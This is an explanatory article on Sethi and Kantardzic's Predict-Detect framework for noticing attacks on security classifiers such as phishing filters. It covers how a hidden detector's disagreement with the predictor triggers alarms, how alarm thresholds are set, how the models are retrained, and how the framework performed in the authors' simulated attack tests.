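# Predict-Detect Classifiers for Data Streams under Attack: Detection without Labels, Retraining and Recovery

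## What problem do paired predictors and detectors solve?

A predict-detect classifier is a pair of machine-learning models that process the same data. The predictor sorts incoming items into classes such as legitimate and malicious, and users see its answers. The detector, whose output is hidden from users, looks for signs that the data have changed, in particular because someone has worked out how to get malicious items past the predictor. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) introduced the name for its own design, but the problem is older and more general. Any classifier that blocks spam, phishing, malware or automated traffic has opponents who study it, and its operator seldom finds out which items were malicious in time to notice that those opponents have succeeded.

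### A phishing filter under attack

A phishing page imitates the site of a bank or shop to collect passwords. Suppose a company trains a filter on several thousand web pages that analysts have labeled legitimate or phishing. The filter uses features, which are measurable properties of a page such as the length of its address or the number of links to other sites. It works well at launch. New pages then arrive in a stream, one after another, and the filter must classify each one before anyone knows its true label.

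An attacker can learn what the filter accepts without breaking into anything. The attacker probes the filter by submitting a page as any customer would, reading the answer, changing the page a little and submitting it again. In the attack that Sethi and Kantardzic simulate, the attacker starts from a single example, searches outward from it and keeps every variation that the filter accepts. The attacker then blends these variations with one another and adds small changes, which yields a large and varied supply of malicious items that the filter will probably let through.

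They ran this attack on a classifier trained on a public collection of 11,055 web pages. Starting at item 10,000 of the stream, the attacker mixed probes into the ordinary traffic at a rate of 5%. Accuracy hardly moved for the next 20,000 items. At item 30,000 the attacker switched to the finished pages, and accuracy dropped steeply. An operator watching accuracy would have seen no reason to act before then, and a more cautious attacker could have probed at an even lower rate.

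To recover, the operator first needs an alarm that signals a problem before any labels reveal it. The operator then gets true labels for some recent pages from what is usually called an oracle, in practice a human analyst with limited time. If accuracy on these pages is well below its old level, the alarm is confirmed and the same labels are used to retrain the filter. If accuracy has held up, the alarm was false and the labels have only shown that the filter still works. After a successful retraining, the attacker finds that the old pages no longer get in and starts to probe the new filter. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, treat this as an endless cycle, so they want to judge a defence by how it performs over many rounds.

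### Changes in the inputs and changes in the labels

Concept drift is the general term for a change over time in the distribution of the data or in the relation between inputs and labels. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, start from the standard identity

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X),

where X stands for the features of an item and Y for its true label. P(X) describes which inputs turn up and how often. P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for an input with those features. Either factor can change while the other stays put.

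For example, people visit the tax office's website far more than usual in the weeks before a tax deadline. The filter receives a different mix of pages, so P(X) has changed, but the tax office's pages are still legitimate. Suppose instead that fraudsters buy a small online shop and leave its pages unchanged, but misuse the card numbers that customers type in. The pages have the same features and arrive as often as before, but their correct label has changed, and so has P(Y|X).

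Whether a change in the inputs does any harm depends on the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with two classifiers trained on different features of the same data, where the same shift leaves the first as accurate as before and ruins the second. If the phishing filter has learned to recognise tax-office pages, the seasonal surge won't make it less accurate. If it has learned to suspect pages that ask for an identity number, the surge could make it much less accurate.

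Drift also makes a classifier look better in the laboratory than it will be in use. Researchers commonly shuffle all samples before splitting them into training and test sets, which lets a model train on malware that did not yet exist when the test samples appeared. Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, used malware samples sorted by date of appearance. According to Baqazi's course slides on that paper, also titled *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, they split the collection in mid-April, with 60,000 malicious samples on each side, and concluded that evaluations must respect chronological order.

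### What is different about drift that an attacker causes

Sethi and Kantardzic distinguish adversarial drift from ordinary drift in three ways. Only the malicious class changes, because the attacker controls the phishing pages but not the pages that banks publish. The change depends on the deployed classifier, since the attacker moves to wherever that classifier is permissive. The attacker also aims to make the classifier fail, so a change in the malicious pages that does not affect accuracy does not count as adversarial drift.

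Most of the later argument rests on the idea that attacks depend on the deployed classifier. If attackers respond to that classifier, then whoever designs it has some influence over which attacks will come. A recorded dataset contains the moves that attackers made against some other classifier, or against none, so it cannot show how they would respond to a new one. Sethi and Kantardzic therefore simulate their attackers, and the strength of their evidence depends on how realistic the simulation is.

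The claim that only malicious items change over time is an idealisation. Real legitimate traffic also changes, for example during tax season, so a deployed detector has to distinguish the two kinds of change. The simulated phishing stream doesn't test this, because its legitimate pages come from the same fixed pool throughout.

So far the attacker has only used evasion, altering inputs at prediction time so that the classifier mislabels them. Poisoning is an attack on the data a model learns from. If an attacker gets users to report thousands of genuine bank pages as phishing while the company is collecting training data, the next version of the filter will block genuine banks. Much of the literature, including the taxonomy that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues applied to the spam filter SpamBayes, calls attacks "exploratory" if they leave the training data alone and "causative" if they affect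 it. The two overlap in any system that retrains, because the stream it classifies now supplies its later training data. Baqazi therefore describes adversarial drift as including both changes that evade the classifier immediately and changes that make later evasion easier.

### Why watching accuracy is expensive

The direct way to notice an attack is to keep measuring accuracy, which requires true labels every day, even when nothing is wrong. In their 2017 paper, Sethi and Kantardzic estimate the cost for a classifier that detects hate speech on Twitter, which then carried an estimated 500 million tweets a day. Labelling 0.5% of them would take 2.5 million labels a day. At one dollar per 50 tweets, this would cost $50,000 a day. It would also take about 350 crowd workers, each labelling ten tweets a minute for twelve hours a day. Most of the labels would be wasted, because they would only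 confirm that the classifier still works.

The example overstates the cost of a plain accuracy check, because the sample needed to estimate a percentage does not grow with the stream. At the same rates, 2,500 randomly chosen labels would cost $50 and would place an accuracy of 95% within about one percentage point. The rarity of attacks is the stronger reason why labels run out. If one page in a thousand is malicious, 2,500 random labels will contain about two or three attacks, and overall accuracy can stay above 99% while the filter misses every attack. Measuring how well the filter catches attacks takes many more labels, or a better way of choosing them.

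Label delay is the time between the classifier's prediction and the arrival of the true label. Ceschin, Botacin and Bifet count it, along with drift and adversarial attacks, among the main difficulties in applying machine learning to security data. If an analyst needs three days to examine a suspicious page and a phishing campaign lasts two, the operator can't measure the classifier's accuracy on the campaign until it is over. Analysts' hours and fees also limit the number or share of items that the operator can have labelled, which is called the label budget.

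Some detectors avoid labels by tracking only the distribution of the inputs, P(X), and raise an alarm when recent pages look different from those in the training set. They would raise a false alarm during tax season, when the filter is still working well, and would miss the shop that changed hands, because its pages look the same as before. They can also miss an attack when malicious pages are a small part of the traffic, because a complete change in 1% of the stream leaves the other 99% unchanged.

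Sethi and Kantardzic think false alarms do particular damage in security. Analysts who have to check one false alarm after another stop trusting the system, and the checks cost money and delay the discovery of real attacks. An attacker can also provoke alarms on purpose, to exhaust the label budget or to influence what the model learns next. The operator therefore wants a signal that needs no labels and responds only to changes that hurt the predictor. Confirming an alarm would still require labels, and Sethi and Kantardzic concede that retraining can hardly do without them. They hope to save the labels otherwise used to find out that nothing has happened.

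### Delaying an attack and recovering from one

Most research on classifier security has tried to make classifiers harder to evade. One approach spreads the decision over many features, so that an attacker has to imitate many properties of legitimate data at once. Another makes the classifier's answers partly random, so that an attacker learns less from probing it. Sethi and colleagues call such defences proactive and measure them by how much effort an attacker needs to degrade the system. Reactive defences shorten the time it takes to discover and repair the degradation. Sethi and colleagues compare the two to ways of protecting a museum piece, where thicker walls and better locks on the vault are proactive, while cameras and an alarm are reactive.

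They give more weight to recovery for two reasons. Delay only postpones the day an attack works, and a defence designed purely for delay offers no help after that. They also point to earlier work in which reactive defenders did as well as proactive ones when nobody knew anything about the attackers beforehand. Delay is still useful, since an attacker who needs a year to get in does less harm than one who needs a day. Their more interesting argument is that some ways of gaining delay make recovery impossible.

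### Data nullification

Sethi and Kantardzic consider an attack that Kantchelian and colleagues called data nullification. An attacker who has learned enough about the legitimate data may produce malicious items that match them in every feature. Suppose 1,000 web pages share one set of feature values, and 800 are legitimate and 200 are phishing. Any fixed rule on those features must either accept all 1,000 and let 200 phishing pages through, or reject them all and block 800 legitimate ones. More labels or a better learning algorithm would not help, because the features contain no information that separates the two groups. The operator has to invent new features and collect new training data for them, which is slow and expensive. The attack is also hard to notice without labels, since the malicious pages have the same feature values as legitimate ones.

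Retraining therefore helps only against attacks that stop short of a perfect copy. Sethi and colleagues use a toy case to show how the choice of classifier affects the odds of a perfect copy. Each item has N features, each 0 or 1. The training data contain one legitimate item, with every feature set to 1, and one malicious item, with every feature set to 0. An attacker sends random combinations until the classifier accepts one. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, and three possible rules compare as follows.

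| Rule for accepting an item | Chance that a random probe gets in | Chance that a successful probe is an exact copy of the legitimate item |
|---|---|---|
| All ten features must be 1 | 1 in 1,024 | Certain |
| One chosen feature must be 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 512 |
| At least one feature must be 1 | 1,023 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,023 |

The strictest rule takes the attacker longest to beat, but only a perfect copy of a legitimate item can pass it, so the operator cannot recover from the first successful attack. Half of all random probes get past a filter that checks one feature, but nearly every item that gets in still has a 0 in another feature, and the operator can retrain on that feature.

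This argument depends on the assumption, made in both 2018 papers, that attackers learn what legitimate data look like only by probing the classifier. That is reasonable for private data such as the mouse movements of a bank's customers, but much less so for phishing, because anyone can open a bank's login page and copy it. Some features still protect the operator because they are hard to copy. For example, the fake page has a different address and has to send the password somewhere else. In the toy case, every feature is also equally informative and equally easy to change, which is seldom true of real features.

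### Where the framework came from

Tegjyot Singh Sethi and Mehmed Kantardzic developed these ideas at the Data Mining Lab of the University of Louisville in a series of papers from 2015 to 2018. Existing research on concept drift covered streams and retraining but treated every change as if no attacker had caused it. Research on adversarial machine learning covered attackers but mostly did not study what happened after the first successful evasion. The gap remains, and *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors on apps from more than a decade, describes the interaction of drift and attack as insufficiently characterised.

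The Louisville group first studied drift, using a warning signal called margin density, the share of recent items about which a classifier is uncertain. By 2017 the group had also built the simulated probing attack, which showed that an attacker could evade this signal by sending only items that the classifier accepts with confidence. In 2018 the group responded by keeping some informative features out of the predictor and training a hidden detector on them, so that an attacker could not learn the importance of those features by probing the predictor.

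## How does the Predict-Detect classifier work?

The operator of a Predict-Detect system watches how often the predictor and the hidden detector disagree. An attacker who has learned only which features the predictor uses will probably get some of the detector's features wrong, so the two will disagree more often.

### Why hide what a feature is worth

Sethi and Kantardzic argue for hiding with the toy case of all-ones and all-zeros items, cut down to two features, X1 and X2. The legitimate training item is (1,1) and the malicious one is (0,0). For a phishing filter, X1 might record whether a page's address is short, and X2 whether its domain is more than a year old. An attacker who tries every combination would get these answers from the same three rules:

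| Item sent (X1, X2) | Both features must be 1 | At least one must be 1 | Only X1 must be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| (0,1) | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| (1,0) | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| (1,1) | Accept | Accept | Accept |

A patient attacker would choose (1,1) against the classifier that requires at least one feature, just as against the one that requires both. The attacker learns from the classifier's answers that setting either feature to 1 turns a rejection into an acceptance, so the safest item has both set to 1. This copies the legitimate item, and the result is data nullification. An attacker who chose an accepted item at random would copy the legitimate item only one time in three, which might leave room for recovery.

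If the predictor checks only X1, changing X2 never changes its output. The attacker therefore has no reason to prefer either value of X2, and one who picks at random will choose the wrong value half the time. Every item sent as (1,0) gets past the predictor but differs from a legitimate item in a way that a model trained on X2 can recognise.

The patient attacker in Sethi and colleagues' simulation trains fifty small classifiers, each on a random half of the features, using its own probes and the answers to them. It keeps only the probes on which at least 45 of the classifiers agree. In the phishing data, an ensemble trained on the defender's data was uncertain about only 19% of the successful attacks when the defender's classifier used all the features, and about 56% when the defender left out a random half. The attacker evaded the classifier almost every time in both cases, and Sethi and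 colleagues concede that hiding features does not delay the first evasion. The benefit is that the attacks still look different from legitimate items.

### Is this security by obscurity?

Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on military cryptography, holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Security researchers also apply it outside cryptography. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle for Intrusion Detection* (Mrdovic and Perunicic, 2008) applies it to systems that look for abnormal network traffic and must withstand mimicry attacks, which imitate normal traffic. A defence that depends on a hidden model seems to violate the principle.

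Sethi and Kantardzic reply that they hide no features. The attacker knows that X1 and X2 exist and submits values for both. The operator misleads the attacker only about how much X2 matters.

I think this reply is only partly convincing. An attacker who has read the paper would suspect that any feature with no effect on the classifier's answers belongs to the detector. In the two-feature example, the attacker would conclude that X2 matters and would only need to find out which value legitimate items take. Probing would not reveal this, but a guess would be right half the time.

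The real secret is what legitimate data look like on the hidden features. It resembles a cryptographic key, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows a defender to keep secret, but how hard it is to guess varies greatly between applications. An attacker would struggle to guess the values of twenty hidden features if the data were private, but a phisher can copy many of the values from the real site.

### Splitting the features between two models

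The design needs two separate sets of features, each good enough to train an accurate classifier on its own. Some systems already have this division, such as Sethi and Kantardzic's example of identity checks that use both a face and a fingerprint, where each model could take one. Most datasets have no such division, and a random split could put most of the informative features on one side.

Their Algorithm 1 therefore ranks the features before dividing them. The tests use the F-value from analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the distance between the class averages with the scatter inside each class. For two classes with n₁ and n₀ training items, n in total, it is

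F = [n₁(x̄₁ − x̄)² + n₀(x̄₀ − x̄)²] / [S / (n − 2)],

where x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the feature's averages in the two classes, x̄ is its overall average, and S is the sum of the squared distances of all items from their own class average. If phishing addresses average 70 characters and legitimate ones 30, and few addresses stray far from those averages, F is large. If both classes average 50, F is zero.

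The algorithm then assigns the ranked features to the models in turn. With two models, one gets the first, third and fifth features and the other gets the second, fourth and sixth. The loop as printed stops after assigning as many features as there are models, which would be only two here, but the accompanying text describes dividing the whole set.

Each model gets its own copy of the training data, in which default values replace the other model's features. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with a five-column table of cars. The predictor's copy keeps columns 1, 3 and 5, which include the make and the year, while the detector's copy keeps columns 2 and 4, which include the colour. Zeros or empty strings fill the other columns. A column with the same value in every row cannot help separate the classes, so training gives the model no reason to use it. Sethi and Kantardzic prefer blanking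 columns to removing them because both models can then receive the same complete item from the stream.

Whether a model ignores a blanked column depends on the type of model. The tests use linear support vector machines, which classify an item by a weighted sum of its features and give a column of zeros no weight. A neural network starts with random weights, and ordinary training does not change the weight on an input that is always zero. If live items then had real values in that column, the random weight would let the hidden feature affect the answers, and an attacker could find it by probing. Blanking the column in live items too would remove this risk. Sethi and colleagues do the equivalent in their own experiment by cutting each incoming probe down to the visible features before classifying it.

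The split reduces accuracy somewhat even without an attack. Sethi and Kantardzic split the features of five security datasets and trained a linear support vector machine on each half. On four datasets, the less accurate of the two models was within one percentage point of a model trained on all the features. On the phishing data, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 92.1%. The split need not be even, and they suggest hiding between 25% and 50% of the important features.

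A more serious difficulty is that the ranking scores each feature separately and ignores the overlap between them. Suppose that the two best features are the length of a page's address and the number of slashes in it, which tend to change together. The algorithm would give one to the predictor and the other to the detector. An attacker who shortened the address to get past the predictor would also remove slashes, and so would fool the detector without knowing that it existed. The paper acknowledges that correlated features can change together and suggests grouping related features before the split, but it tests only the simple ranking.

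### From disagreement to an alarm

Algorithm 2 runs on the live stream. For each item X_t it compares the two models' labels and sets Dis(X_t) to 1 if they differ and to 0 if they agree. It then updates a moving average:

PD_t = λ · PD_(t−1) + (1 − λ) · Dis(X_t), with λ = (N − 1)/N.

PD_t is the disagreement rate, weighted towards recent items. The operator chooses the chunk size N, which sets how quickly old items lose influence. With N = 500, λ is 0.998, so a new item has a weight of 0.2% in the average, and that weight halves after about 346 more items. The system needs to store only one number to track the rate.

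*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) used this kind of average to track a classifier's error rate, which requires true labels. In 2017, Sethi and Kantardzic adapted the idea to margin density. Predict-Detect later replaced margin density with disagreement.

The operator also needs to know how much disagreement is normal. To find out, they divide the training data into ten bands, train both models on nine of them and measure how often the models disagree on the tenth. Repeating this for each band gives ten disagreement rates. Their average is the reference, PD_Ref, and their standard deviation is σ_Ref. The same procedure gives a reference accuracy and its standard deviation.

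The system raises an alarm when

|PD_t − PD_Ref| > θ · σ_Ref.

The operator sets the sensitivity θ. Sethi and Kantardzic use θ = 3 when half the stream is malicious and θ = 1.5 when malicious items are rare. Because the rule uses the absolute difference, an unusual fall in disagreement can also trigger it. But if the reference is 2% and the permitted deviation is three percentage points, a fall can't trigger it, because disagreement can't go below zero.

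One weakness of this rule is that σ_Ref measures how much disagreement differs between bands of training data, and small bands differ more by chance than large ones. The alarm instead needs a measure of how much the moving average fluctuates, which depends on N. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives the long-run variance of such an average as σ² · w/(2 − w), where σ² is the variance of a single observation and w is the weight on the newest one, here 1/N. If the true disagreement rate is 2% and items are independent, the moving average for N = 500 has a standard deviation of about 0.0044.

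An operator with 1,500 training items would have a σ_Ref of about 0.011 from chance alone, because each band holds 150 items. At θ = 3, the alarm would sound only if disagreement rose by more than three percentage points, which is over seven standard deviations of the moving average. An operator with 100,000 training items could have a σ_Ref as low as 0.0014. An increase of 0.4 points, less than one standard deviation of the moving average, would then set off the alarm, and false alarms would be constant. Real bands also differ for reasons other than chance, which would make the problem less severe for the second operator.

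Two other papers set the limit more directly. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* chooses the multiplier to meet a target false alarm rate, using simulation if necessary. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that also counts disagreements between models. It repeatedly samples held-out data from before deployment, records the disagreement in each sample, and raises an alarm when live disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of those values. Either approach could replace θ · σ_Ref without changing the rest of Predict-Detect.

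### What happens after an alarm

After an alarm, the system by default collects the next N items and sends them all to the oracle for labeling, while the predictor keeps answering users. The system confirms the alarm if the predictor's accuracy on these items is more than θ standard deviations below the reference accuracy. The operator then retrains both the predictor and the detector and calculates new reference values.

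For streams where malicious items are rare, Sethi and Kantardzic replace accuracy with the f-measure. The f-measure combines the share of flagged items that are malicious with the share of malicious items that the predictor flags. They also label only a selection of the collected items.

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how long each step takes. Let N = 500, PD_Ref = 0.02, σ_Ref = 0.01 and θ = 3, so that the alarm sounds when disagreement passes 0.05. An attack begins in which half the stream is malicious. Every malicious item gets past the predictor, but the detector recognises 80% of them. The two models still disagree on 2% of legitimate items. The disagreement rate then heads for

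0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.41.

It does not jump there at once, because the moving average still carries the period before the attack. After t items its expected value is

PD_t = 0.41 − 0.39 × 0.998^t.

This is about 0.035 after 20 items and passes 0.05 after 40. Because the items arrive in random order, the alarm would usually come between the 25th and 55th items. By the 40th item, about 20 malicious ones have got in.

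The system then collects 500 items, of which about 250 are malicious, and all of those get past the predictor too. The predictor's accuracy on the collected items is therefore about 50%, which confirms the alarm if its accuracy used to be 95%. The operator can start retraining after about 540 items, 500 of which are collected for labelling, plus the time analysts need to label them.

A faster detector would barely help here. Halving N to 250 would raise the alarm only 20 items earlier, although it would also halve the default number of items to collect. The operator could save far more by confirming the attack on a small first batch. Fifty labels would be plenty to distinguish 50% accuracy from 95%, but probably too few to train good new models.

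### Retraining with the old split or a new one

Sethi and Kantardzic test two ways to retrain. PD-NoShuffle retrains the predictor and detector on the new labels, with the same features as before. PD-Shuffle runs Algorithm 1 again on the labelled items to re-rank the features and divide them between the two models again.

In the two-feature example, the labelled items after the attack include legitimate ones at (1,1) and malicious ones at (1,0). X1 no longer separates them, so the predictor cannot recover if it is still restricted to X1. A new split can move X2 into the predictor, which then classifies every item correctly. But X1 cannot help the detector, because the attacker already copies it. The attacker can also now learn about X2 by probing, so the next successful attack will be an exact copy of the legitimate item.

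Real datasets give the operator more options. The phishing data have 46 features, and an attacker who gets past the predictor hasn't necessarily matched the legitimate pages on the visible half of them, because a predictor usually accepts many values that legitimate pages seldom have. Retraining on the same features can exclude some of these values. It is still the weaker option when attacks have changed which features are informative, and in the paper's tests with repeated attacks it was about two percentage points less accurate on average.

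Keeping the old split hides the detector's features through every round. A new split exposes some of them to probing, and Sethi and Kantardzic warn that an attacker might learn the full set over several rounds, though they had found no documented case. They recommend trying the old split first, checking its accuracy by cross-validation, and changing the split only if the accuracy is poor.

The algorithm as printed calculates new reference values after retraining but does not reset the moving average. In the worked example, PD_t would be about 0.28 when the new models start, far above the limit of 0.05. The alarm would sound again on the next item, and the system would probably request two or three more batches of 500 labels before the average came down. The program used in the experiments presumably did reset the average, since PD-Shuffle used a single batch of 500 labels on each of the test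 streams with one attack.

The other problem is that the new training set can be small. Algorithm 2 retrains on the labelled items alone, so a filter that began with several thousand pages may continue with 500. If the operator derives the new reference values from those 500 by the same ten-band method, each band holds only 50 items. With a disagreement rate of 2%, chance alone would make σ_Ref about 0.02. With θ still at 3, disagreement could then rise by six percentage points before an alarm, so the system would be less sensitive after its first recovery than at launch.

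### How small an attack can the alarm detect?

The worked example assumed that half of all items were malicious. Three quantities determine what happens at other rates. Let m be the malicious share of the stream, q the share of attacks that fool the detector as well as the predictor, and d the share of legitimate items on which the models disagree. If every attack gets past the predictor, the legitimate items contribute (1 − m)d to the disagreement rate and the attacks contribute m(1 − q). In the long run, disagreement settles at

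(1 − m)d + m(1 − q).

If the reference was equal to d before the attack, the increase is m(1 − q − d), and the settled rate exceeds the alarm limit only if

m(1 − q − d) > θ · σ_Ref.

If d = 0.02 and σ_Ref = 0.01 as before, but only 5% of the stream is malicious, the detector has to catch more than 62% of the attacks at θ = 3, or more than 32% at θ = 1.5, for the settled rate to pass the limit. Random fluctuations could still set off the alarm below these percentages, but the operator could not count on it.

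Sethi and colleagues measured how often attacks on a model with half the features also fooled a model trained on the hidden half. Their attacker was the patient one that discards doubtful probes, and they chose the hidden features at random. Combining their values for q with the illustrative d and σ_Ref gives the smallest malicious share at which the settled disagreement rate reaches the limit:

| Dataset | Attacks that also fooled the hidden-feature model | Smallest malicious share at θ = 3 | Smallest malicious share at θ = 1.5 |
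|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 67% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Mouse movements, humans and bots | 65% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| Phishing pages | 47% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits, 0 and 8 | 32% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Handwritten digits, 1 and 7 | 32% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

These thresholds would change with the real values of d and σ_Ref, but they show how much the design depends on the share of malicious traffic. Even on the synthetic data, where two attacks in three fooled the hidden model, disagreement would rise by about 15 percentage points if half the stream were malicious, but by only about 1.5 points if 5% were.

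Small attacks also take longer to detect. With 5% malicious items, a detector that catches 80% of them and θ = 3, disagreement settles at 0.059, just above the limit of 0.05. The moving average takes about 730 items to reach the limit, compared with 40 when half the stream was malicious. Lowering θ to 1.5 reduces the 730 items to about 240 but causes more false alarms.

The formula also shows that if ordinary traffic changes on the detector's features and d rises from 2% to 6%, the alarm sounds even though nobody has attacked and the predictor may be as accurate as ever. Changes that leave both models' labels the same do not raise the alarm. For this reason, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) expects comparing models to cause fewer false alarms than signals based on a single model. It also notes that the comparison misses changes that affect all the models in the same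 way. In Predict-Detect this happens when q = 1, meaning every attack fools both models. Disagreement then falls slightly, to (1 − m)d, while the predictor misses every attack.

Very rare attacks don't trigger the alarm even if the detector is perfect. With q = 0 and θ = 3, the malicious share must exceed about 3.1% to trigger it. If one item in a thousand is malicious and the detector catches every one, disagreement rises from 2% to 2.1%, well within the moving average's normal fluctuations.

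## How well did Predict-Detect find attacks and recover in its authors' tests?

In Sethi and Kantardzic's tests, Predict-Detect raised an alarm after every simulated attack. It usually regained most of the lost accuracy using labels for 2.5% to 7% of the items. In the main tests, half of all items in the streams were malicious, and at that share even a mediocre detector pushes disagreement far above the limit.

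### How AP-Stream simulates an attack

Their simulator, AP-Stream, extends the group's earlier Anchor Points attack, the probing method described at the start. Anchor points are the probes that the classifier accepts. AP-Stream first runs the whole attack against the trained predictor and stores the results. This produces four pools of items: the dataset's legitimate items, its malicious items, the attacker's probes and the finished attack items.

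AP-Stream then builds the stream by drawing items at random. Legitimate items always come from the first pool. Malicious items come from the dataset until the probing phase begins, when it starts to mix in probes. Once the attack phase begins, all malicious items come from the pool of finished attacks. The experimenter chooses the share of malicious items, the probing rate and when each phase starts. Sethi and Kantardzic kept the probing rate at 5% to avoid setting off alarms, so the tests don't measure whether a detector could notice the probing.

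The attacker here is the patient one from the previous section. Before building its attack, it discards every probe that its own ensemble classifies with confidence below 0.8.

### Datasets and methods

The tests used four datasets, all small by the standards of a live service:

| Dataset | Items | Features | Legitimate and malicious class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 500 | 10 | Two clusters of random numbers |
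| CAPTCHA | 1,886 | 26 | Mouse movements of humans and of bots |
| Phishing | 11,055 | 46 | Genuine and phishing web pages |
| Digits | 1,499 | 16 | Handwritten 0s and 8s |

The digits are a standard classification task unrelated to security. The synthetic data are very easy to classify because any one of the ten features is enough to separate the classes. Every feature averages 0.75 in the legitimate class and 0.25 in the malicious class, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the halfway point is five standard deviations from either average.

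Sethi and Kantardzic compared five methods on these streams. The first never retrains, and serves to measure how much damage an attack does if nobody responds. The second, AccTr, receives the true label of every item immediately after classifying it and tracks its error rate with the moving average of Ross and colleagues. Sethi and Kantardzic call AccTr unrealistic and use it as an upper limit. The third is their earlier margin-density detector, MD3. The last two are versions of Predict-Detect, one that keeps the old feature split after an attack and one that makes a new split.

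All five use an ensemble of fifty linear support vector machines as their predictor, and each machine uses a random half of the features available to the ensemble. In Predict-Detect, the ensemble has only the predictor's share of the features, which is half of the original set in the main tests. Every result is an average over ten runs.

### One attack

The first test used a stream of 20,000 items. Probing began at item 1,000 and the attack at item 10,000. The chunk size N was 500, so each alarm led to 500 labels, and the sensitivity θ was 3.

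| Method | Synthetic | CAPTCHA | Phishing | Digits | Items labelled | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 74.2% | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.9% | 0% | No |
| All items labelled | 95.7% | 97.7% | 93.8% | 95.6% | 100% | Yes |
| Margin density | 74.2% | 73.9% | 68.5% | 71.7% | 0% | No |
| Predict-Detect, old split | 85.4% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 91.8% | 2.5% to 5% | Yes |
| Predict-Detect, new split | 93.7% | 96.5% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 2.5% | Yes |

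The percentages under each dataset are accuracies over the whole stream. A classifier that makes no errors for the first 10,000 items and then accepts every item, half of them malicious, scores 75%. The never-retrained predictor (first row) came within a point of that on the synthetic and CAPTCHA data, so the attack evaded it almost completely. Margin density did no better because it never raised an alarm.

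Predict-Detect came much closer to the fully labelled tracker. On average it was 2.1 percentage points behind with a new split and 4.5 points behind with the old one. The old split did slightly better on the CAPTCHA data but much worse on the synthetic data.

Averaging accuracy over the whole stream makes recovery look better than it was, because the first half came before the attack. On the synthetic data, the old split's 85.4% average could mean an accuracy as low as 71% after the attack began, and the new split's average could mean one as low as 87%. By the arithmetic of the previous section's example, only about 540 of the 10,000 items after the attack began would have passed before retraining. The predictor retrained with the old split must therefore have kept making many errors, even though the attack was detected promptly.

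### Five attacks in a row

The second test repeated the cycle five times in a stream of 100,000 items. In each block of 20,000, the attacker probed the current predictor and then attacked it for 10,000 items. Sethi and Kantardzic raised N to 1,000. The table gives accuracy, with the number of alarms in brackets.

| Method | Synthetic | CAPTCHA | Phishing | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 55.1% (0) | 54.8% (0) | 50.7% (0) | 52.9% (0) |
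| All items labelled | 94.8% (5) | 97.6% (4) | 95.7% (5) | 95.0% (5) |
| Margin density | 54.9% (0) | 54.9% (0) | 62.4% (2) | 73.0% (2) |
| Predict-Detect, old split | 87.7% (5) | 96.5% (6) | 93.1% (6) | 91.5% (7) |
| Predict-Detect, new split | 90.5% (5) | 96.8% (5) | 94.7% (5) | 93.5% (5) |

Averaged over the four datasets, Predict-Detect trailed the fully labelled tracker by 1.9 points with a new split and by 3.6 points with the old one. Margin density detected some attacks on the phishing and digits data, but on average it trailed the tracker by 34.5 points and beat the predictor that was never retrained by only 7.9 points.

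The tracker raised only four alarms on the CAPTCHA data. It can hardly have missed a successful attack, because misclassifying half of 10,000 items would have added five percentage points to its error, which totaled 2.4%. One of the attacks probably failed against the model it had already retrained. On three of the datasets, the old split raised one or two more alarms than there were attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic attribute such extra alarms to false positives, which waste labels because checking them shows no real loss of accuracy.

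Sethi and colleagues found that the same kind of ensemble, trained on all the features, was 93.1% accurate on the original phishing data. The fully labelled tracker reached 95.7% over five attacks, even though it lost accuracy each time while it gathered new training data. Once labelled, the simulated attack pages must therefore have been easier to tell from legitimate pages than real phishing pages were, so recovery from real phishing attacks could be harder.

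### Where the low labelling figures come from

Sethi and Kantardzic emphasise that their framework needs few labels, with savings of more than 94% over full labelling. The labelled share follows directly from the set-up of the test:

labelled share = alarms × items labelled per alarm / length of the stream.

In the single-attack test, each alarm uses 500 labels out of 20,000 items, or 2.5%, so two alarms use 5%. The old split used 4.18% on the phishing data, or about 836 labels per run, which isn't a multiple of 500 because the number of alarms varied between runs. In the five-attack test, each alarm uses 1,000 labels out of 100,000 items, or 1%. Five alarms use 5%, and the seven alarms on the digits data used 7%.

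The share of items that need labels would change with the frequency of attacks even if the detector worked equally well. It would be 20% if an attacker returned every 5,000 items and 0.5% if one returned every 200,000. Accuracy also depends on this frequency. About 500 attacks get through while the system collects 1,000 items, which lowers accuracy by 2.5 percentage points if the cycle lasts 20,000 items and by 10 points if it lasts 5,000. The number of false alarms and the number of labels needed for each recovery are the figures that carry over to other streams.

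The tests also left out a cheaper alternative to full labelling, which is to label a small random sample all the time. If an operator labelled 1% of the five-attack stream at random and bought 1,000 more labels after each attack, the total would be 6%, the same as the old split's average. In the first 1,000 items of an attack, the operator would get about ten labels, and about five would reveal an error. At the normal 95% accuracy, ten labels would reveal an error only about half the time, so the operator would notice the attack, but several hundred items later than Predict-Detect would. A delay of 500 items in every cycle would lower accuracy by 1.25 points.

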